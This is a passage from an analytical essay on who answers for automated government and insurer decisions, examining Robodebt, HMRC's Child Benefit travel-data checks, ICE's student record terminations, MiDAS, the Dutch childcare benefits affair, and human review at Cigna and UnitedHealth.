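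Scott Morrison, later prime minister, became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. He asked Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, for options to protect the integrity of welfare payments. The department sent him a minute on 12 February 2015 that included the averaging proposal. The Royal Commission read the minute as an acknowledgement that averaging needed new legislation and would probably give wrong fortnightly incomes. On 20 February, Morrison authorised the two departments to develop the proposal together.

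The legal objection disappeared during that work. Withnell told Kimber and another Social Services official, Paul McBride, that the revised scheme would not use the kind of averaging they objected to. According to Information Age's account of the findings, he described it as the old last-resort method, which needed no change in the law. He knew this could not be true, because the department had staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year and could not reach 867,000 cases unless a computer averaged by default. The proposal then went to Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee as one of 51 from the social services portfolio. The version ministers received did not mention averaging or the legal problem, and they approved it on 25 March 2015.

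The emails show fairly precisely who knew what and when, although responsibility at first seems spread across too many people to assign. The trouble was that "averaging" could mean either a method officers used as a last resort or one the computer applied by default. The people who approved the scheme could each believe, or later say they had believed, that it meant the officers' method, which was already familiar.

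### Why tribunal rulings did not stop averaging

A person who disputed a debt could ask the department to review it and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. In 2014, after talking to their lawyers, Human Services staff concluded that reviews and appeals already dealt with the risk of inaccurate debts. But Mason, at Social Services, warned that the department could not let any averaged debt "reach a tribunal" and would have to investigate fully whenever someone asked for a review.

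If officials handle reviews in that way, people who object get the careful treatment that the scheme has removed for everyone else. Their debts may be reduced or cancelled before reaching a tribunal, and the department learns nothing about the people who paid without objecting. Mason also foresaw that the scheme might discourage appeals by giving people the false impression that they could succeed only with their own documents.

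Some cases did reach the tribunal, and from 2017 its members set aside debts because an average was not evidence of what anyone had earned in a particular fortnight. Each ruling settled one person's debt but did not oblige the department to treat the next person differently. The tribunal did not routinely publish decisions at this first level, so other recipients could not easily find them or rely on them. The department accepted the rulings and kept using the same formula rather than contest them at a higher level, where it would have risked a public decision against the whole method. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's statement that "the system itself would stay in place" until people changed the rules.

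The Commonwealth Ombudsman was better placed because he could examine the whole scheme. He opened an investigation in early 2017 and asked Social Services for its legal advice. Wilson, by then a deputy secretary, left the 2014 advice out of the first response. When the Ombudsman asked again, the department sent it with newer advice that supported the scheme. The Royal Commission later called the newer advice incorrect and said it resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. A covering explanation also misled the Ombudsman into thinking that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme was consistent with the law and with policy. An accurate answer might not have ended the scheme, since an ombudsman can only make recommendations, but it would have made the department's legal doubts public two and a half years earlier.

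The scheme ended quickly once the government's senior lawyers were involved. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging process did not comply with social security legislation. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court made orders against the method in a case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. The following year the government decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. This supports part of the case for single rules. Appeals had corrected one debt at a time for years, whereas this change of position covered everybody, including people who had never complained.

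### What the Commonwealth paid

The scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). One of them was Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne. In 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan, the government took A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, and she could not afford medical care for her sick daughter.

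According to Carney, the government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. It also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle the first class action. Lawyers returned to court after the Royal Commission uncovered information that the first settlement had not taken into account, and the government agreed to a second settlement in 2025. Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026 (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). It is worth A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each. The two settlements and the repaid or written-off debts total about A$2.4 billion.

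The government also needed a law to stop the compensation from counting as income when it calculates benefits. That law received royal assent on 18 September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that claimants should have their money before the end of the year. Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported that the company that financed the class action has gone to an appeals court over its payout.

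These consequences were large, but they fell on the Commonwealth as an organisation. Taxpayers provide the money, and no official's salary or career depends on the amount. The second settlement is more interesting for accountability because the Commonwealth had to pay again due to evidence about what individuals knew.

### Six people and two findings of corruption

Holmes put her referrals of individuals in a sealed chapter so that publicity would not prejudice later proceedings. She sent six names to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which was then only a few days old. In April 2024 the Commission decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the Commissioner had mishandled a declared conflict of interest concerning one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation. Deputy Commissioner Kylie Kilgour led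 the investigation and held private hearings on 35 days. The Commission published the results on 11 March 2026 in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) and the full report.

| Person and post | Allegation in the referral | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, Human Services | Helped to write a Cabinet submission that hid averaging and its legal problem | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services officials |
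| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager, Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman in 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, Human Services | Held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the scheme's legal basis in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, Human Services | Took part in misleading Cabinet, and concealed the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
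| Scott Morrison, Minister for Social Services | Knew the submission was misleading, or dishonestly avoided an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

Both adverse findings were for misleading other officials, not for designing an unlawful rule or applying it to half a million people. Kilgour concluded that Withnell had deceived Kimber and McBride, and through them their department, but she was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet. She thought it possible that by late February 2015 his colleagues had persuaded him that no legislation was necessary. Wilson's misconduct came about two years after Cabinet approved the scheme.

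That partly reflects what the commission could consider. Its task covered particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and the law defines corrupt conduct mainly as dishonesty, partiality or breach of public trust. An official who approved averaging because they sincerely but carelessly believed it was lawful would probably not meet that definition, however many people received false debts.

No prosecution followed either finding. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decides on the balance of probabilities, whereas a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. More importantly, a prosecutor cannot use what the two people told the commission in its hearings, although the commission obtained a fuller explanation there than anyone had before. Withnell admitted in the hearings that he had drafted the changes that made averaging seem to disappear, and that he had always known the scheme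 depended on averaging. Kilgour thought a reasonable doubt would remain without those admissions, and she reached the same view about Wilson.

Michael West Media, an Australian news site critical of the outcome, suggests that Holmes might have done better to refer the six directly to prosecutors. That is uncertain, because prosecutors would have started with the Royal Commission's evidence, which Kilgour considered insufficient by itself, though a police investigation might have found more.

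The finding on Morrison matters most for the question of who answers for a rule. Morrison's *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* quotes Kilgour as writing that she did "not accept that Mr Morrison should have realised" that the submission was misleading. He is an interested party, but the quotation agrees with press accounts that the NACC attributed his failure to notice to shortcomings in the departments. The NACC also heard evidence that officers had long used averaging as a last resort, which made his account more credible than it had seemed to Holmes. It seems reasonable that a minister with 51 proposals in a budget should be able to rely on what officials tell him. But if he can, the person with the authority to approve the rule does not have to answer for it, and the officials who misled others answer only for misleading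 them.

### The public service's own findings

The Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards in the federal bureaucracy, came closer to judging how officials had run the scheme. In a separate process, it examined 16 current and former officials and found in 2024 that 12 of them had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Campbell committed 12 of the breaches.

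This does not contradict the later finding that she was not corrupt, because the code also requires care and diligence, and an official can breach it without being dishonest. That standard is more useful for a faulty decision rule than one that requires dishonesty, because most people who keep such a rule going are probably incurious or afraid of bad news, and only a few will lie about it. The penalties were weak because an agency can reprimand, fine, demote or dismiss an official who still works for it, but can do little to someone who has left. Campbell had resigned in 2023, and Withnell and Wilson had retired by the time the anti-corruption commission reached them.

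De Somerville told reporters in March 2026 that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising". A finding of misconduct against a retired official is a minor consequence compared with losing A$11,500 overnight.

### An accountability gap, or accountability that nobody used?

As defined earlier, an accountability gap exists only when no forum can make anyone explain a harm and face proportionate consequences. Robodebt does not meet the first part of this definition, because the Royal Commission could make people explain what happened. The averaging formula was easy to read, and the people who wrote it were alive and identifiable. The commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. Although it complained of a lack of direct evidence, it could reconstruct most of the story from emails and briefs. The automation did not prevent this, and having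 a single formula to examine probably helped.

Ordinary controls could also have stopped the scheme before it began. Mason found the fault in a week without seeing any code. Human Services could have asked its own lawyers whether averaging was lawful, and Social Services could have passed on Mason's email in November 2014. Information Age quotes the anti-corruption commission's view that, with competent independent legal advice, the programme "very likely" would not have been approved without a change in the law, if at all. The Ombudsman asked the right question but received a misleading answer. To that extent, Australia had the accountability it needed, but officials evaded it or neglected to use it. Carney describes the result as an almost total breakdown of institutional checks, which is fair, though several of them broke down because somebody withheld information.

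The second half of the test is harder to dismiss. The Commonwealth paid a great deal, perhaps in proportion to the harm. The most serious findings against individuals were for deceiving colleagues and the Ombudsman, and for several people the disciplinary findings came too late to carry a penalty. No individual has been penalised for the 794,000 debts themselves. Better use of the existing forums would have exposed the fault sooner, but it probably would not have changed that, because nobody had been made responsible for the debts as a whole.

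A week after the first joint meeting on the proposal, the heads of the two departments signed an agreement that promised "a shared understanding of, and responsibility for, policy objectives and program outcomes". In practice, Human Services left the law to Social Services, and Social Services left the running of the scheme to Human Services. A *rule owner* with authority over both would have had to sign a statement that averaging was lawful as a default, and to stop the scheme when the tribunal first ruled against it, but neither department had one.

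## Do the same failures appear in other mass decisions by governments?

Responsibility for Robodebt was split between two departments, but HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had similar problems on its own in 2025 with a scheme it had piloted the year before. Over about three months, HMRC stopped Child Benefit payments to 23,794 people because flight records suggested they had left the country. It later found that more than half of them were entitled to the money. The fullest account is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the UK parliament.

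### What HMRC tested and what it ran

Child Benefit goes to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it depends on people to report a move abroad. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, which receives passenger details from airlines. These details show who intended to travel, including people who cancelled or missed the flight. The Home Office warned HMRC that the details could not establish where anyone lived without further enquiries.

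The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC gave the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office identified those who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Experienced staff then looked for each person in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which British employers deduct tax from wages, and removed from the list anyone who still seemed to have a job in the UK. HMRC immediately stopped payments to the others and asked them to prove they lived in the country. If they did not reply, it ended their benefit.

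HMRC concluded that 61 per cent of the people it investigated were no longer entitled, compared with 50 per cent in its other checks on Child Benefit. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments and that a full programme would save £366 million over five years.

The rollout that began in August 2025 differed from the pilot in three ways. HMRC had planned to use staff from tax credits, an older benefit, who knew this kind of work, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. The PAYE check takes some judgement, such as telling a pension from a wage, and HMRC thought it too complicated for beginners, so it moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after payments had stopped. It also gave people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page form with 73 questions, while the pilot's form had 14 questions.

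In the third change, which nobody at HMRC chose, the Home Office matched claimants against five years of travel instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had started, because the proportion of claimants matched looked the same as before. The longer period made it more likely that HMRC would question parents about an absence that ended before their child was born. Other people came under suspicion because they had flown out and come home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel. Residents of Northern Ireland, about 800 of whom were in the rollout, could fly abroad, return through Ireland and cross the land border without appearing in the data again.

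| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by PAYE check | 527 (13%), before payments stopped | 5,327 (22%), after payments stopped |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The missing PAYE check cannot explain the whole fall from 54 to 38 per cent, because the auditors' counts in both columns include the people whom the check removed. Moving the check could not by itself change the share of ineligible claimants, but it did change who lost money in the meantime. In the pilot, HMRC stopped payments to 3,656 people, of whom 39 per cent were eligible. HMRC could have worked out from its own results before the rollout that this figure would have been 46 per cent without the check. In the rollout, it was 59 per cent.

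HMRC attributes the rest of the increase to a later decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably also helped some ineligible people. The five-year period also seems likely to have contributed, since an absence that ended three years ago is poor evidence of where someone lives now. The number of ineligible people is uncertain. Some who did not reply may have been eligible, and HMRC first decided 507 of the undecided cases against the claimant and then reopened them.

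Keeping the PAYE check at the start would have spared roughly 5,300 people. HMRC would still have stopped payments to the other 8,829 eligible claimants, because in the pilot it also stopped payments before asking for evidence. A National Audit Office press summary puts the number of eligible people affected at "over 8000", which leaves out those whose payments stopped but whom the PAYE check later cleared.

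### Who approved the changes

HMRC told the auditors that operations staff, analysts and policy staff had agreed at a workshop in May 2025 to move the check and lengthen the form, and had "felt empowered" to decide this at working level. HMRC's internal audit disagreed in December. It found that the scheme had no Senior Responsible Owner, the British civil service's term for the person accountable for a project, and that no committee was responsible for approving the move from pilot to routine work. Nobody had formally assessed the changes' possible effects.

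A board outside HMRC, led by the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, reviews this kind of data sharing. HMRC asked it in June to let the pilot become routine, and the board agreed in July, two months after the workshop. HMRC had not told it about the changes. HMRC considered them internal matters that arose after the data had been shared, and its agreement did not require it to report changes made after the pilot. The board told the auditors that it would expect to hear of major changes. It had approved the scheme based on results from a procedure that included the employment check, while HMRC was preparing to run one without it. Robodebt's approval had a similar weakness, since "averaging" could mean either of two methods.

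Each change was defensible on its own. HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information from people with rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, so it used a longer form to ask for it. Moving the check solved a staffing problem. But HMRC justified stopping payments immediately by citing the pilot's high proportion of ineligible claimants, and that proportion depended on the check. A *rule owner* with a duty to answer for the total would have had a reason to notice this, but the people at the workshop had no such duty. They were few and worked for one organisation, so the "many hands" of a long chain of suppliers and agencies cannot explain why nobody noticed.

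This evidence has a weakness, because auditors who examine a failure will often find a missing signature, whether or not it caused the failure. A senior owner under the same pressure to start might have signed off on all three changes, although there would certainly have been someone to question afterwards.

HMRC had considered the effect on eligible claimants beforehand. Its equality assessment predicted a "small additional administrational burden" for less than 1 per cent of all recipients; 1 per cent of 6.9 million families is 69,000. A more useful figure would have been the share of eligible people among those who lost their payments.

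HMRC also says it made no automated decisions, because its staff followed guidance and suspended each payment by hand. That may be accurate, but the staff were working through a list without the check most likely to show which entries were wrong.

### How HMRC found out

HMRC opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks, then expanded quickly. Telephone calls from the people affected rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, when HMRC realised it had to act. The following week it opened another 5,240 enquiries, more than in any other week, and it stopped at the end of the month.

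HMRC's other measures gave no warning. It counted the ineligible claims it found and the losses it prevented, but did not directly measure what happened to eligible people. It also monitored complaints about Child Benefit as a whole. These did not rise, which is unsurprising because the scheme affected about one family in 290. Newspapers, members of parliament and the Treasury Committee, which oversees HMRC, began raising individual cases in mid-October.

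Once HMRC accepted there was a problem, it quickly trained the temporary staff to carry out a simpler version of the check it had thought too difficult for them. It applied this version to the open cases and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. By the end of December it had settled 93 per cent of the cases in which the claimant was eligible. Robodebt was just as easy to repair in principle, but its officials took four years to stop it.

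HMRC apologised and, by April 2026, had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation, or about £63 each. HMRC presents the small number of complaints and payments as reassuring. But claimants had to show loss or distress to be compensated, and many people will not pursue a claim once the missing benefit has arrived. The auditors mention no penalty for any official. HMRC moved the work to another directorate, set up a director-led group to oversee it, and restarted it in March 2026 at 50 enquiries a week. The first rollout still saved an estimated £60 million, compared with the £128 million HMRC had expected for the year.

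### Foreign students and a crime database

HMRC's suspicion was reasonable but badly applied, whereas officials in the United States that same year applied a rule that had no basis in the regulations. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, runs SEVIS, a database of foreign students. In 2024 the office in charge of it terminated about six students' records itself, usually in emergencies such as a threat of violence at a school. Between January and early May 2025 it terminated about 5,500.

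Much of what is known about the method comes from the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment* (2025), in which Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, an assistant director at ICE. His staff called the exercise the "Student Criminal Alien Initiative", but no document described it. Between 10 and 20 federal employees, with help from contractors, ran just under 1.3 million students' names through the National Crime Information Center, a police database that also includes missing persons and people who were arrested but not convicted.

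The search took two to three weeks and produced more than 16,000 hits. Staff discarded those that matched the wrong person and sent just over 6,400 names to the State Department, which issues visas. According to Watson, every name came back. The State Department had revoked more than 3,000 valid visas, and the other students' visas had already expired. (An expired visa does not make a student's presence unlawful, because a visa only permits entry.)

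The often-repeated figure of fifteen minutes refers to one batch of 735 names. Watson sent the batch to the State Department at 4.58 p.m. on 1 April. At 3.35 p.m. the next day the department returned two lists. It asked how to prioritise revoking the visas of students on the first, and asked Homeland Security to terminate the SEVIS records of those on the second. At 3.50 p.m. a division chief at Homeland Security replied with an instruction to terminate all the students' records, including those of students on the first list. Fifteen minutes would have allowed 1.2 seconds to consider each student.

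That alone does not prove that nobody looked at the cases. Watson testified that his staff had already reviewed the hits one by one and sorted them by charge and outcome. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, says it remains unclear whether this review spared anyone. If it did, the results suggest that it did so without applying the legal test. Akshar Patel, the plaintiff at the hearing, had been stopped for speeding, and the file ICE gave the court recorded "case dismissed".

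The regulations count a criminal conviction as a failure to maintain student status only if the crime was violent and could carry more than a year in prison. *Bushireddy v. Lyons*, decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia in March 2026, concerned a graduate whom police had arrested for shoplifting in 2023. She had no conviction, shoplifting is not a violent crime, and ICE's spreadsheet had "DISMISSED" beside the charge. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found the termination arbitrary and capricious, the American legal standard for official action without adequate reasons. The government's record of how it had decided consisted of a few emails and several pages of a redacted spreadsheet.

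The government checked for students it had confused with someone else in the police database and found 23 among thousands, so the matching was excellent by that measure. But the government wrongly assumed that a correct match was a good reason to terminate a record. The number of wrongful terminations is therefore unknown, though probably far above 23.

It was also hard to establish who had decided what. Watson said ICE had acted on instructions from the department's leadership, and named the official in charge of the effort for his office. The government had redacted the name of the division chief who sent the email, and the judge had to ask for it. The record gave failure to maintain status as the reason for Patel's termination, which the government's lawyer conceded was not the right choice. He could not say who had selected it from the menu, and guessed that it could have been a contractor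 or a junior employee.

Courts acted much sooner than they had in Australia. Students sued across the country, and judges began issuing emergency orders within days. ICE then restored every record terminated under the initiative, including those of students who had not sued. AIP dates the reactivations to 25 April 2025, about three weeks after the email.

The repair was incomplete because SEVIS keeps a permanent history of each termination and, more seriously, the State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. The students can stay, but any who go home need a new visa to return. Sooknanan wrote that no court could review the visa revocations. Two days later, a judge in Boston allowed a university group's challenge to them to proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*, 2026).

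Later rulings have mostly gone the same way. A South Dakota court found for a postdoctoral researcher, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). In *Mashatti v. Lyons* (2026), decided on 9 July, Judge Richard Leon of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for a data engineer whose drink-driving charge had been dismissed. He wrote that the government "should be ashamed of itself" and noted that courts had almost unanimously rejected the argument that restoring the records had ended the dispute. The government has appealed some orders, including one to the Sixth Circuit in July 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *B.K. v. Noem*.

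These judgments set aside the decisions, and the one in Bushireddy's case also bars the government from terminating her record again without a legal basis. They do not penalise any official. The students had to find lawyers before suing, and the statute they sued under does not provide damages.

### Fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

From October 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, as Robodebt later did with annual earnings. It then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

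The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. It found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by the computer alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. The difference does not measure the effect of staff involvement, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. The state refunded about US$21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for the violation of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to settle for US$20 million.

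The Dutch childcare benefits affair lasted longer and depended less on a computer. The tax authority treated small faults in a parent's paperwork as grounds to reclaim a whole year's allowance, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a risk model to help choose whom to check, and one of the factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then applied the harsh reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld for years. An error in the model would have done much less damage if the repayments had been proportionate to the faults.

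The Dutch case had the greatest political consequences of any of these cases. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned the next month. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, stayed on as caretaker, won the March 2021 election and formed another government. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality and later €3.7 million for an illegal fraud blacklist. Both fines were payments from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority, partly because the state has immunity for carrying out its public tasks. Recognised victims receive at least €30,000. Nearly 70,000 people had applied by the time registration closed, and the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them by 2025.

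### A sample made of failures

These cases are known because they went wrong. The British auditors state that they open investigations "in circumstances where concerns have been raised with us", and the American evidence exists because students sued. The cases therefore cannot show how often mass decisions fail, or whether they fail more often than caseworkers would. They also cannot show that a missing owner causes failure without a count of the schemes that had no owner and ran well.

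HMRC's own figures show how much the selection can distort. Its other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error half the time, and its tax credit enquiries about 40 per cent of the time. So 50 to 60 per cent of the people investigated had apparently done nothing wrong, close to the 59 per cent in the rollout. Those enquiries caused no comparable scandal, perhaps because they were smaller or required less paperwork and so did less harm, or perhaps because fewer people noticed. HMRC also counted the pilot a success, although it stopped payments to 1,411 eligible people.

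The cases show that the pattern is not limited to Australia or to one kind of software. In all of them, the organisation acted on a suspicion and left the individual to disprove it, so it discovered most of its mistakes only when people objected. Correction took from weeks in Britain to many years in the Netherlands. The percentages in the table cannot be compared because each organisation counted a different group of people.

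| Case and rule | Volume | Share found wrong | Who approved it | How the error surfaced | Who bore consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Child Benefit: stop payment if flight data suggest 12 weeks abroad | 23,794 people in the first rollout | 59% eligible or cleared by employment check | Board approved the data sharing; staff workshop approved two of the three changes | Telephone calls, press, members of parliament | Claimants lost income for a time; HMRC paid £3,200 |
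| US student records: terminate after a match in a police database | 1.3 million names; about 5,500 terminations | No official figure; ICE restored all records | "Leadership" at Homeland Security; a division chief for one batch | Lawsuits | Students, many still without visas; no damages under the statute used |
| Michigan MiDAS: find fraud from mismatched records or unanswered questions | 62,784 findings reviewed | 85% by computer alone; 44% with staff involved | State unemployment agency | Appeals, lawsuits, official reviews | Claimants; the state paid refunds and a settlement |
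| Dutch childcare benefits: reclaim a full year's allowance for small faults | Nearly 70,000 applicants for redress | More than 40,000 applicants recognised as victims by 2025 | Tax authority, with the support of the courts | Parents' lawyers, journalists, members of parliament | Families; the cabinet resigned; the tax authority paid fines |

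## Can human reviewers take responsibility for individual outcomes?

HMRC could say that it made no automated decisions because staff suspended each Child Benefit payment by hand. Many organisations similarly rely on *human review*, in which a person checks an individual automated outcome. If an employee looked at the case, the organisation can name that employee as the person who decided it. Whether the employee can answer for the outcome depends first on how much time they had to review the case.

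For the agency with 100,000 benefit claims, the cost of checking every result depends on the time spent on each.

| Time per case | Hours for 100,000 cases | Working time for one full-time employee |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 33,333 | 20 years |
| 2 minutes | 3,333 | 2 years |
| 10 seconds | 278 | 2 months |
| 1.2 seconds | 33 | Less than a week |

A reviewer with 20 minutes can read the file, compare it with the law and perhaps telephone someone, but a reviewer with ten seconds can do little more than accept the result. Agencies rarely have the staff for 20-minute reviews, as the backlog behind Robodebt showed. *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* (Clyde, 2021) argues that an organisation with enough people to review every decision, and to justify each one as their own, would not need the automation. This is slightly too strong, because checking a prepared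 file can be quicker than starting from nothing, although the time saved shrinks as the check becomes more careful.

### What a reviewer needs besides time

A reviewer also needs information that could lead to a different answer, because someone who sees only the result and the facts the software used will usually agree with the result. The reviewer must know the subject and the software's weaknesses, and must have the authority to depart from the result. Managers must not punish reviewers for doing so, since that would deny them the authority in practice.

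*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a reviewer in human resources who uses software that rates applicants from their CVs. Her managers strongly encourage her to use it and leave her little time to assess candidates herself. She has too little training to know that the software is unsuitable for some of the posts she fills.

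A reviewer who has to explain a rejection can truthfully say that the tool's rating seemed the fairest method available in the time she had. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable person should accept this answer as satisfactory, because she doesn't understand the tool well enough to justify relying on it. Disciplining her would not achieve accountability either, since her managers chose the training, deadlines and incentives. Yet the rejected applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the reviewer's department but not from her managers. In Bovens's terms, the reviewer cannot give the forum questioning her the account it needs.

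### Denials in batches at Cigna

Cigna, a large American health insurer, had doctors sign its automated denials. Many states require a doctor at the insurer to review a claim before it is rejected on medical grounds. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Cigna's doctors signed these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending 20 minutes on each claim would have taken about 100,000 hours.

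The system, PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the system marked the claim for denial. An ordinary medical review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had previously found it cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them, but batch signatures made it worthwhile to refuse them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about US$2.4 million.

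Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At the average speed, that would take about 40 hours. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters, "We literally click and submit."

This account relies on internal documents and on former employees, several of them anonymous. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the claim that its doctors could reject claims without examining them was "incorrect".

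One of the rejected claims was for a US$350 blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor ruled in his favour seven months after the test. Van Terheyden, a physician himself, had received a letter signed by a doctor at each stage of Cigna's review, but the second doctor's reasoning was not much better than the first doctor's click to deny the claim. A closer review does not guarantee a better decision if the reviewer applies the same bad criterion.

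Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Their health plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He wrote that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan. He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that reserves such denials for qualified health professionals.

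Drozd was deciding whether the case could continue, so he assumed that the patients' allegations were true, including the figure of 1.2 seconds, without finding that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He did find, on the evidence before him, that three of the six plaintiffs were wrong to believe PxDx had processed their claims, because they had not received the letter that Cigna said it always sent after a PxDx denial.

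In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that it had broken the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". By then the court had dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, but some plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask in late October for permission to sue on behalf of a class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027.

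### UnitedHealth's prediction of how long patients need care

The lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023 concerns nH Predict, a tool further removed from the final decision. It estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man with a fractured leg and ankle, received about 19 days of rehabilitation before the company stopped paying. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates in place of doctors' judgement.

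UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told the trade publication Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need. The company says coverage decisions follow federal criteria and the terms of the plan.

The company can be right only if its staff were free to disagree with the estimate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relays a report by STAT, a health news site, that managers had set a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days projected. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average, staff could give one patient longer but would have to give others less. Potter (2026), a longstanding critic of the industry, adds in the commentary *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It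 Actually Stands* that employees could be disciplined for missing the target. No court has yet ruled on whether this happened. If it did, staff had formal authority over the result but risked discipline for using it.

The lawsuit is also the source of the widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. Potter explains that the figure is the share of denials reversed on appeal, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We can't tell from those appeals how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, so 90 per cent is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, though it is a reason to examine the remaining denials.

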